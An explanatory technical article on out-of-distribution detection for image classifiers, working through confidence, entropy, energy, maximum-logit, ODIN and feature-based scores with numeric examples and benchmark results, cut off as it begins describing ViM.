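# Out-of-distribution detection using classifier confidence and related scores

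## What an out-of-distribution score is and what it is asked to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing, while a classifier is in use, that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). The task exists because an ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, because those are its only outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and points out that the network may even be highly confident if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions practical cases, including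 a diagnostic system that encounters a disease missing from its training data and a driving system that should hand control to a human when the scene is unknown.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a single number assigned to each input. It should be high for inputs that resemble the training data and low for inputs that don't. Most commonly used scores are based on quantities the classifier already computes.

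### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is given a photo of an aeroplane and produces a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax probability of cat is then exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)), or about 0.95. The largest softmax probability is the network's confidence, which papers also call the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

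A confidence of 0.95 for cat measures only how strongly the classifier favors cat over dog, so it isn't strong evidence that the picture shows a cat. The two probabilities must sum to one whatever the picture shows, and with two classes the confidence cannot fall below 0.5. The softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, because its output depends only on the difference between them. Logits of 1 and −2 give 0.95, as does any other pair with the same difference. The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, retains their overall size. Other scores measure how far an input's features, the activations of the layer just before the logits, lie from those of the training data.

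An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a function S(x), and a detector is that function plus a threshold τ. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) states the usual rule: the detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it as OOD otherwise, with τ chosen so that a fixed share of in-distribution (ID) inputs, most often 95%, is accepted. Setting τ this way requires only ID data. A score that doesn't require retraining the model is called post-hoc. Some papers use the opposite scale, in which unfamiliar inputs get high scores, so it is worth checking the direction before reusing code.

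A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that among inputs with confidence near 0.8, about 80% of its answers are correct, and likewise at other levels. The threshold rule does not depend on calibration. Halving every confidence and τ would ruin a model's calibration but leave the detector's decisions unchanged. Conversely, a model that gives 0.8 to every input and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish one input from another. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticize research on predictive uncertainty for often conflating these two uses of confidence.

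### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, as when the cat-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane, and every label it can choose is wrong. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label is usually still available after a covariate shift, but the classifier may not choose it.

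Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the set of labels does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is still the correct label and a good classifier should produce it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts damage an input so badly that the task no longer makes sense, but acknowledges that nobody has fixed a universal boundary between the two cases. Anyone building a detector has to choose a convention before measuring its performance, because that choice determines whether flagging the blurry dog counts as a success or a false alarm. Most benchmarks test only semantic shift, so in practice "OOD" usually means "from a class the model never learned".

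OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly differ from them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which has classes such as apples and bottles, as near-OOD and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing in general appearance. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much of the visual world that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were sorted.

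### Three jobs for one number

People put at least three different questions to these scores. Does this input come from a new class? Is the model's answer to this input wrong? And, given a whole batch of inputs without labels, what share of the model's answers is right? Suppose the cat-dog classifier meets these four pictures:

| Picture | Classifier's answer | New class? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
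| Sharp photograph of a cat | cat | no | no |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | cat | no | yes |
| Dog photographed at night | dog | no | no |
| Aeroplane | cat | yes | yes |

A perfect detector of new classes flags the aeroplane and accepts the blurred dog, even though the classifier mislabels the dog. A perfect failure detector flags both. The third job is to estimate accuracy, which is two thirds over the three animal pictures. A confidence of 0.67 on each of the three would average to the right accuracy but wouldn't help find the picture the model got wrong. Estimating accuracy depends on something like calibration, while the other two jobs depend on ranking.

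The usual justification for OOD detection is that classifiers make errors on unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues observe that benchmarks instead test whether the score recovers an "outlier" label that is unrelated to whether the classifier was right. They give the example of a classifier for apes and bears. A meerkat and a house number belong to new classes, but an ape of a breed missing from the training data is hard to classify as an inlier or outlier, because its breed is unfamiliar but "ape" is still the correct label. The standard protocol also rewards a score for accepting ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because those count as "inliers".

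How much OOD inputs overlap with the inputs that cause errors depends on the model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on detecting runways from a landing aircraft, stress that a model can be right on some OOD inputs and wrong on some ID ones, so OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for catching errors. Some researchers therefore define the region to reject by where a particular model fails. Terminology also varies. Lu and colleagues use "misclassification detection" for errors on ID inputs only, whereas Jaeger's "failure detection" covers errors on inputs from any distribution.

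Training that makes a network better at detecting OOD inputs can make it less reliable on familiar ones. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100 twice, once in the ordinary way and once with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 from MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-100 itself it had a higher error rate among answers that passed a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds. This comparison covers one pair of networks and an easy OOD set, so it shows only that the conflict can happen. They propose using two scores, so that the system accepts an answer only if an OOD score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. In their tests, the extra OOD score helped with far-OOD inputs but added little for near-OOD inputs.

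### AUROC and FPR95

The two standard measures both start from a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs, each with its score.

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With few enough inputs one can compute it by hand. Let three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and let two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ID–OOD pairs. The inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 beat both OOD inputs, which makes four correctly ordered pairs. The input at 0.6 beats 0.3 but loses to 0.7. That makes five out of six, or 0.83. (A tie counts as half.)

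The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls. In the example, the detector first accepts two of the three ID inputs, then the OOD input at 0.7, then the last ID input, then the last OOD input. The area under the curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, or five sixths again.

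AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not change it if the order is preserved. Failure detection uses the same calculation, with correct answers in place of the ID inputs and wrong answers in place of the OOD inputs. Interpreting an AUROC of 0.93 therefore requires knowing which two groups it compares.

AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. FPR95 uses a single threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of the three ID inputs means accepting all three, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.6. The OOD input at 0.7 is then accepted and the one at 0.3 is rejected, so FPR95 is 0.5.

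The literature uses the name FPR95 for two different measures. The definition above treats ID as the positive class, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a score called ODIN. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this version. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues instead make OOD the positive class. This version fixes the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches and reports the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. On the toy scores, the detector must reject everything up to 0.7 to catch both OOD inputs. That also rejects one of the three ID inputs, so the figure is 0.33 instead of 0.5. AUROC is the same either way. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers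 that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation, so FPR95 columns from different papers may not be comparable.

### Where the idea came from

Two papers from the mid-2010s did much to set up the problem, though their figures describe networks that are now outdated. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept those a network classified with the highest confidence. For a digit classifier trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked nothing like digits but received at least 99.99% confidence, for every digit. ImageNet networks were harder to fool. Evolving pixels independently reached a median confidence of only about 22%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more, and evolving regular, repeating patterns raised the median to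 88%. Adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds, but it cut the ImageNet median from 88% to 12%. Their leading explanation was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part where the training examples lie. All of these images came from a search for high confidence, so the experiment shows that such inputs exist but gives little evidence of how often a deployed classifier would meet one.

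Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether confidence might be useful anyway. Their point was that a misleading probability can still rank inputs well. They proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for two tasks, detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs, and tried it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". For errors, AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. A selection of their OOD results:

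| Training data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST digits | random Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST digits | letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 held-out topics | 0.75 | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

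The noise row best supports their argument. The digit classifier's average confidence on pure noise was 91%, which is far too high if read as a probability, but the AUROC was 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The weblog row shows the limit of this approach, since confidence did little better than chance at separating weblog text from the similar newswire text.

Another experiment in the paper illustrates the difference between novelty and error. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a speech classifier that handled noise well, with background sounds raising its error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Its confidence was a poor guide to whether a recording contained noise, with an AUROC of 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise. They concluded that softmax statistics alone were of no use there, which is too harsh given an AUROC of 0.94 for babble, but they plausibly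 explain that the noise made classification only slightly harder, so confidence barely changed. A detector based on confidence would have missed many of the recordings with restaurant noise, but this would matter little to someone who only wanted to catch wrong answers, because the noise added very few.

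## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The cheapest OOD scores need nothing beyond the logits. A classifier with K classes gives each input K logits, f₁ to f_K, and a score reduces them to one number. Any such reduction throws information away, and the scores differ mainly in what they throw away. Three invented inputs to a three-class classifier show the main differences:

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
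|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 1 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 9 | 9.00 |
| B | 5, −1, −3 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 5 | 5.00 |
| C | 9, 8.8, 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 9 | 9.60 |

A detector that rejects the least familiar of the three would reject C if it used confidence and B if it used energy.

### Confidence and entropy

Confidence is max exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ). The reasoning is that training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 on familiar inputs and does nothing comparable for unfamiliar ones. Computing confidence takes only the one pass through the network that the classifier already needs to give an answer.

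Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the largest term makes it easier to compute by hand. For A this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−6) + exp(−8)), or 0.997. Each of B's logits is 4 lower than A's, so the gaps between logits are the same, which gives the same confidence. In C the top two logits are 0.2 apart, and the confidence drops to 0.55.

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal shares. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that an OOD input can produce a flatter softmax and so a higher entropy. The OOD score is therefore −H. Entropy can also separate inputs that have the same confidence. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

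Ordinary entropy gives very little weight to small probabilities, which matters when there are hundreds of classes. The generalised entropy score (GEN), which Xixi Liu, Lochman and Zach introduced in 2023, replaces each term by pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, and takes the negative of the sum. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum and a class with probability 0.5 contributes 0.87, compared with 0.007 and 0.35 in ordinary entropy. GEN is therefore much more sensitive to how the remaining probability is spread over unlikely classes. With many classes, the sum usually covers only the most probable ones, so that hundreds of negligible probabilities don't dominate it.

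GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, so it works on any trained softmax classifier. However, A and B have the same softmax probabilities, so GEN, like any other function of those probabilities, gives them the same score.

### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit is the largest fᵢ before the softmax. The energy score is log Σ exp(fᵢ), often called the log-sum-exp. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a replacement for confidence that needs no retraining and has no parameters to tune. They define energy as −log Σ exp(fᵢ), so familiar inputs have low energy and the score is the negative energy. Like confidence, both scores need only a single pass through the classifier.

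The two scores are close relatives of confidence. Write m for the maximum logit and L for the log-sum-exp. Confidence is exp(m) divided by Σ exp(fᵢ), and the denominator equals exp(L). Taking logarithms gives:

log confidence = m − L

For C this is 9 − 9.60 = −0.60, and exp(−0.60) is 0.55, as in the table. Adding a constant to every logit raises m and L by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The softmax discards only the common level of the logits, since the probabilities determine every gap between them.

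Liu and colleagues use the identity to argue that confidence is a poor OOD score. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher log-sum-exp, and log confidence is the difference between the two, so much of the useful signal cancels. In an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

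Rearranging the identity gives L = m − log confidence, so energy is the maximum logit plus a term that grows as confidence falls. This term is negligible for A and B and is 0.60 for C. It cannot exceed log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, because confidence cannot fall below 1/K. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives this bound as the reason energy and the maximum logit behave so similarly.

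The bonus also explains why energy ranks C as the most familiar of the three inputs, although the classifier is nearly undecided about it. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. C's large logits suggest that it resembles two of the training classes, so a detector of new classes may be right to accept it. But the classifier's answer on C is little better than a guess between those two classes, so a failure detector should flag it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on two types of network and found that those based on probabilities, such as confidence and GEN, caught errors on familiar inputs best.

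### How strong is the case for energy?

Liu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that energy is aligned with input density, meaning how common inputs of that kind are in the training distribution. Their argument starts from the training loss, which for an example with correct class y is −log p_y, or L − f_y. A small step that lowers this loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others. If the correct logit is already the largest, the step raises L overall, so training tends to increase the energy score of familiar inputs.

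Ordinary training moves energy scores in a direction that helps detection, but the loss doesn't tie them to input density. Adding a constant to every logit of one input changes its energy score by that constant but doesn't change its loss. Two classifiers can therefore have identical losses on every training example and still rank inputs differently by energy, so the score's usefulness has to be tested.

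In the original experiments, with a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six OOD datasets, replacing confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers, even though FPR95 improved on both. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80% to 74% and the average AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.796.

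Later figures for CIFAR-10 seem to favor confidence instead. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list an FPR95 on near-OOD data of 48% for confidence and 61% for energy. These figures come from the OpenOOD leaderboard, which, unlike Liu and colleagues, treats OOD as the positive class when computing FPR95, so the two results may describe opposite ends of the same curve. The AUROCs can be compared directly and are almost equal, at 0.880 for confidence and 0.876 for energy on near-OOD data, and 0.907 for confidence and 0.912 for energy on far-OOD data. On a ten-class problem, the choice between confidence and energy seems to matter less than the 2020 FPR95 figures suggest.

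### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Classifiers with ReLU activations, a common type of network, become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf analysed this problem in 2019, and Liu and colleagues cite their work for the result that these networks can produce arbitrarily high confidence on OOD inputs.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function. Along a straight line away from any point, each unit can switch only a finite number of times, so beyond some distance none of them switches again. Every logit is then a linear function of the distance t, fᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢt. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others grows in proportion to t, so the softmax probability of that class approaches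 1.

Take three classes with slopes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and no offsets:

| Distance | Logits | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 5.07 |
| 40 | 20, 8, 4 | above 0.9999 | 20.0 |

Nothing about the input has become more typical of the first class. Its logit has grown fastest only because of the direction of travel.

The energy score rises along this line too, so using it instead of confidence would not fix the problem. The energy score would help if all the slopes were negative. With slopes of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, confidence at distance 40 is 0.98, but the energy score has fallen to about −4. Whether all the slopes are negative depends on the network and the direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't fix the problem either, because the same rise still happens at a greater distance.

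The argument describes what happens as an input moves arbitrarily far from the training data, which a photograph cannot do because its pixel values have a fixed range. It is more directly relevant to unbounded inputs, such as unscaled sensor readings. It also requires the network to be piecewise linear, and transformers are not, because they rescale the activations separately for every input.

Xu and Yang offer a different explanation for overconfidence on inputs whose pixel values are in the normal range. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying each feature's activation by a weight, summing the products, and adding a constant. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that a few weights accounted for most of the total for a class. An OOD input that activates the corresponding features gets a large logit even if it has little else in common with the class. Such an input would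 have a high maximum logit and energy score as well as high confidence.

To test this, Xu and Yang retrained networks with a cap on how much any single weight could contribute, then used the energy score to detect OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.916, which fits their explanation. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it stayed at 0.825. The dominant weights may matter less there, or the cap may do little about what makes near-OOD inputs hard to detect.

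### Many similar classes

Confidence has another weakness when the training classes overlap. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that large datasets such as ImageNet contain many classes that look alike. A classifier can recognise the general kind of object in an image and still spread its probability over several similar classes. Its confidence is then low even though the image resembles the training data.

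Suppose a 1,000-class classifier is given an image of a terrier and assigns a logit of 10 to each of five terrier breeds and −4 to every other class. It is then given an image of an unfamiliar object and assigns a logit of 4 to one class and −4 to the rest.

| Picture | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0.20 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.75 | 4 | 4.3 |

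The unfamiliar object gets a much higher confidence score than the terrier. The maximum logit and energy both correctly rank the terrier as more familiar, because neither score divides a fixed amount of probability among the five breeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the maximum logit with ResNet-50 networks and found the pattern their argument predicts. Using it instead of the maximum softmax probability raised the average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.872 on ImageNet and from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, a dataset of 365 types of scene. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the two scores had practically equal AUROCs, at 0.901 and 0.902.

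The Places365 average overstates the gain on realistic inputs, though. About half of the average gain comes from one set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 scene types missing from the training data, the hardest and probably the most realistic of the five tests, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

A second experiment in the paper tests the reasoning more directly. If low confidence is normal for some classes, a score should compare an input's probabilities with what is typical for its class. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the softmax outputs of validation images separately for each predicted class to get one template per class. They then scored new inputs by how far their probabilities were from the closest template. This method reached an AUROC of 0.887 on ImageNet and 0.858 on Places365, about as good as the maximum logit. So softmax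 probabilities contain useful information when there are many classes, but taking only the largest one is a bad way to extract it. Hendrycks and colleagues still preferred the maximum logit because it is simpler and the template method needs extra unlabeled ID data.

The same reasoning applies when a network labels every pixel of a street scene. At the border between a road and a pavement, confidence dips because the probability is split between two familiar classes, but the maximum logit can stay high. On a set of real driving images with motorcycles, bicycles and trains held out as unfamiliar objects, the AUROC was 0.877 for confidence and 0.926 for the maximum logit. Both scores still produced many false alarms along the edges of objects.

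Some classifiers can give an image several labels, such as both "dog" and "chair". They have a separate yes-or-no output for each class and no softmax, so confidence has no natural definition. The maximum logit still works, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the COCO dataset. Applying a softmax to the logits to compute confidence lowered the AUROC by about 20 percentage points.

But a large number of classes doesn't guarantee that the logit-based scores will outperform confidence. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared the scores on four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The maximum logit and energy did better than confidence on the two convolutional networks and worse on the two transformers. On one of the transformers, ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.798 for confidence, 0.759 for the maximum logit and 0.707 for energy. All four networks had the same classes, so something about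 the network or its training must also determine whether the common level of the logits is informative.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Its original purpose was calibration, with T fitted on held-out ID data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the most probable class doesn't change. At T = 10, the confidence of A and B falls from 0.997 to 0.50, and that of C falls from 0.55 to 0.41.

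Temperature affects OOD detection only if it changes the order of the confidences, which can happen only with three or more classes. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits (5, 3, 3) has a confidence of 0.79 and one with logits (5, 3.8, −5) has a confidence of 0.77, so the first seems slightly more likely to be in-distribution. At T = 10 their confidences are 0.38 and 0.44, and the order is reversed.

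When T is large, the logits divided by T are small, and exp(z) is approximately 1 + z for small z. The softmax confidence is then roughly (1/K) × (1 + (m − f̄)/T), where m is the maximum logit and f̄ is the average of all K logits. So at high temperature, confidence ranks inputs by how far the maximum logit is above the average, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the logits closest to the maximum. This explains the reversal above, since the third logit of −5 lowers the average. No temperature can separate A from B, because a constant added to all the logits still cancels.

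The energy score also has a version with a temperature, T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T), but Liu and colleagues found that raising T from 1 to 1,000 made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart, so they recommend leaving it at 1. By the same approximation, the score tends towards the average logit plus a constant as T rises. This may explain the result, because the average logit performed close to chance as a score in the multi-label experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.48 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other.

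### ODIN

ODIN combines a high temperature with a small change to the input. It takes four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and find the leading class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's log-probability, at temperature T, with respect to every pixel.
3. Shift each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the probability.
4. Run the altered input through the network and record its confidence at temperature T.

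The altered input is x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(x; T)), where p is the probability of the most probable class. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel changes by the same amount.

The shift raises confidence on nearly every input, so it helps detection only if it raises confidence more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. To a first approximation, the log-probability increases by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the pixel gradients. Suppose two inputs start with equal confidence, and this sum is 300 for the familiar one and 100 for the unfamiliar one. With ε = 0.001, their log-probabilities rise by 0.3 and 0.1, so the familiar input now has higher confidence. If the gradients were larger on unfamiliar inputs, the same shift would make detection worse.

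ODIN's main practical problem is choosing ε and T. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their main comparison because it assumes that both can be tuned for each source of OOD data. Someone deploying a detector usually doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so results obtained with such tuning are optimistic. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a later variant called Generalized ODIN sets the perturbation size using ID data alone, but it also changes how the classifier is trained.

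ODIN's benefit over the simpler scores is modest. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 36%, compared with 33% for energy, and the two were within about one point of each other on CIFAR-100. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined ODIN with the maximum logit, the AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.888 on ImageNet and from 0.858 to 0.865 on Places365.

That gain requires two forward passes and one backward pass per input instead of a single forward pass. Gursoy and Mansard timed several scores on a CIFAR-10 benchmark using one H100 graphics card:

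| Score | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 19.2 |
| Confidence | 25.6 |
| Energy | 26.9 |
| ODIN | 39.1 |
| GEN | 84.8 |

These times reflect the code as much as the methods. GEN needs only one forward pass, and Gursoy and Mansard attribute its slowness to overhead in their implementation. The differences among the first three are also too large to come from arithmetic on ten logits. A backward pass can be a bigger obstacle than the extra seconds, since many deployed systems are set up to run a network forwards only.

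### Adjusting the logits before scoring

More recent methods try to correct the logits before applying a standard score. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) rescale the logits without retraining the network or using training data. The scaling factor has to differ between inputs, because multiplying every input's logits by the same positive number would not change how the inputs rank by maximum logit.

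Gursoy and Mansard instead compute each class's average logit over at most 5,000 ID validation images, subtract these averages from the logits of each new input, and compute energy from the result. They are concerned that some classes get systematically larger logits than others on familiar data, so a high energy score may reflect which class has the largest logit as well as how strong the evidence is.

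For example, suppose the average logits for three classes are 4, 0 and 0. Inputs with logits (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) have the same raw energy score of 6.0. Subtracting the averages changes the logits to (2, 0, 0) and (−4, 6, 0), with energy scores of 2.2 and 6.0. A logit of 6 therefore adds less to the score in a class that usually has high logits.

The idea is plausible but brought no improvement on its own. Averaged over the four ImageNet networks, the AUROC on ordinary OOD data was 0.818 for plain energy and 0.813 for the corrected version. On adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make the classifier fail, the AUROC was 0.610 for plain energy and 0.608 for the corrected version. Gursoy and Mansard therefore present the corrected energy as a component of a larger detector, not as a replacement for the standard score.

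That larger detector, TriScore, adds two more signals. One estimates the smallest change in the features that would bring the leading class level with its rivals. The other measures how much the softmax probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. TriScore uses ID data to put the three signals on a common scale, then gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for each input. It raised the average AUROC on adversarial images to 0.658 and had the highest AUROC of the 16 methods tested on each of the four networks.

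These results apply to a narrow setting. The adversarial images came from ten attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector, and TriScore did not withstand attacks designed against it. The images still show ImageNet objects, so the test is closer to failure detection than to finding new classes. An AUROC of 0.658 is also low in absolute terms. On ordinary OOD data, TriScore averaged 0.827, behind seven of the 15 other methods. It also requires three forward and three partial backward passes per image.

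Much of the improvement seems to come from combining different signals, regardless of which ones. Gursoy and Mansard got a slightly higher average on the adversarial images, 0.668, when they merged the rankings from three existing scores: confidence, GEN, and the distance from an input's features to the nearest features in the training set. This distance cannot be computed from the logits alone.

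## Scores computed from the network's internal features

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features z plus a constant, and the weights for each class form one row of a matrix W. Any part of z at right angles to every row of W therefore does not affect the logits, so no score computed from the logits depends on it.

Suppose two classes have the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Inputs with features (4, 1, 0.5) and (4, 1, 2) both get logits of 4 and 1, so they have the same confidence and energy scores. If the third feature is nearly always close to zero on familiar data, the second input looks suspicious, but only a score that uses the features can detect this.

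How much feature information the logits leave out depends on the network. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and the 1,000 weight rows of an ImageNet classifier span at most 1,000 directions, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the logits. The transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the number of classes, so its logits may determine its features completely. If they do, feature scores can still help, but only by using the same information differently.

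### Splitting the features: CORE

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the features into a part that lies along the weights of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it. If w is the predicted class's row of W, the two parts are:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The classifier assigns both example inputs to the first class, so both have the parallel part (4, 0, 0). Their residuals are (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 2). The residual is perpendicular only to the predicted class's weights, and the 1 in both residuals produces the other class's logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk's description of the residual as everything the classifier discards is therefore too strong.

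CORE averages the residuals of each class's training images and keeps only the direction of the average. For a new input, it computes the cosine of the angle between the input's residual and the stored direction for the predicted class. If the stored direction is (0, 1, 0), the two example inputs get cosines of 0.89 and 0.45. CORE then standardises this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and adds the two standardised scores.

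Yang, Kim and Bahk tested CORE and 16 other scores on five networks, with eight OOD datasets for each. These are the average AUROCs for CORE and its two components:

| Network and training data | Energy | Residual direction | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
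| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

CORE beat both of its components on every network. Its overall average of 0.849 was the highest of the 17 methods, ahead of 0.836 for a normalised form of the Mahalanobis distance described below. But the ImageNet tests used only about 1% of the training images for each method, or 13 per class, and CORE needs less data than most of the other methods. With the whole training set, CORE averaged 0.879 on the three ImageNet networks, compared with 0.863 for normalised Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100, a method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances did better than CORE on both networks.

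CORE adds the two signals because they come from perpendicular parts of the features and so should fail on different inputs. Perpendicular parts can still be statistically related, so this has to be measured. On familiar data, the correlation between the signals was at most 0.32 on four of the networks and 0.49 on the WideResNet. CORE's typical failures are on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble a training class, since their residuals can point the same way as that class's. With CIFAR-10 images as OOD data for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, CORE's AUROC was 0.774, below the 0.792 of energy alone.

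### ViM

ViM, which Wang, Li, Feng and Zhang introduced in 2022, uses the length of a residual instead of its direction. It takes four steps:

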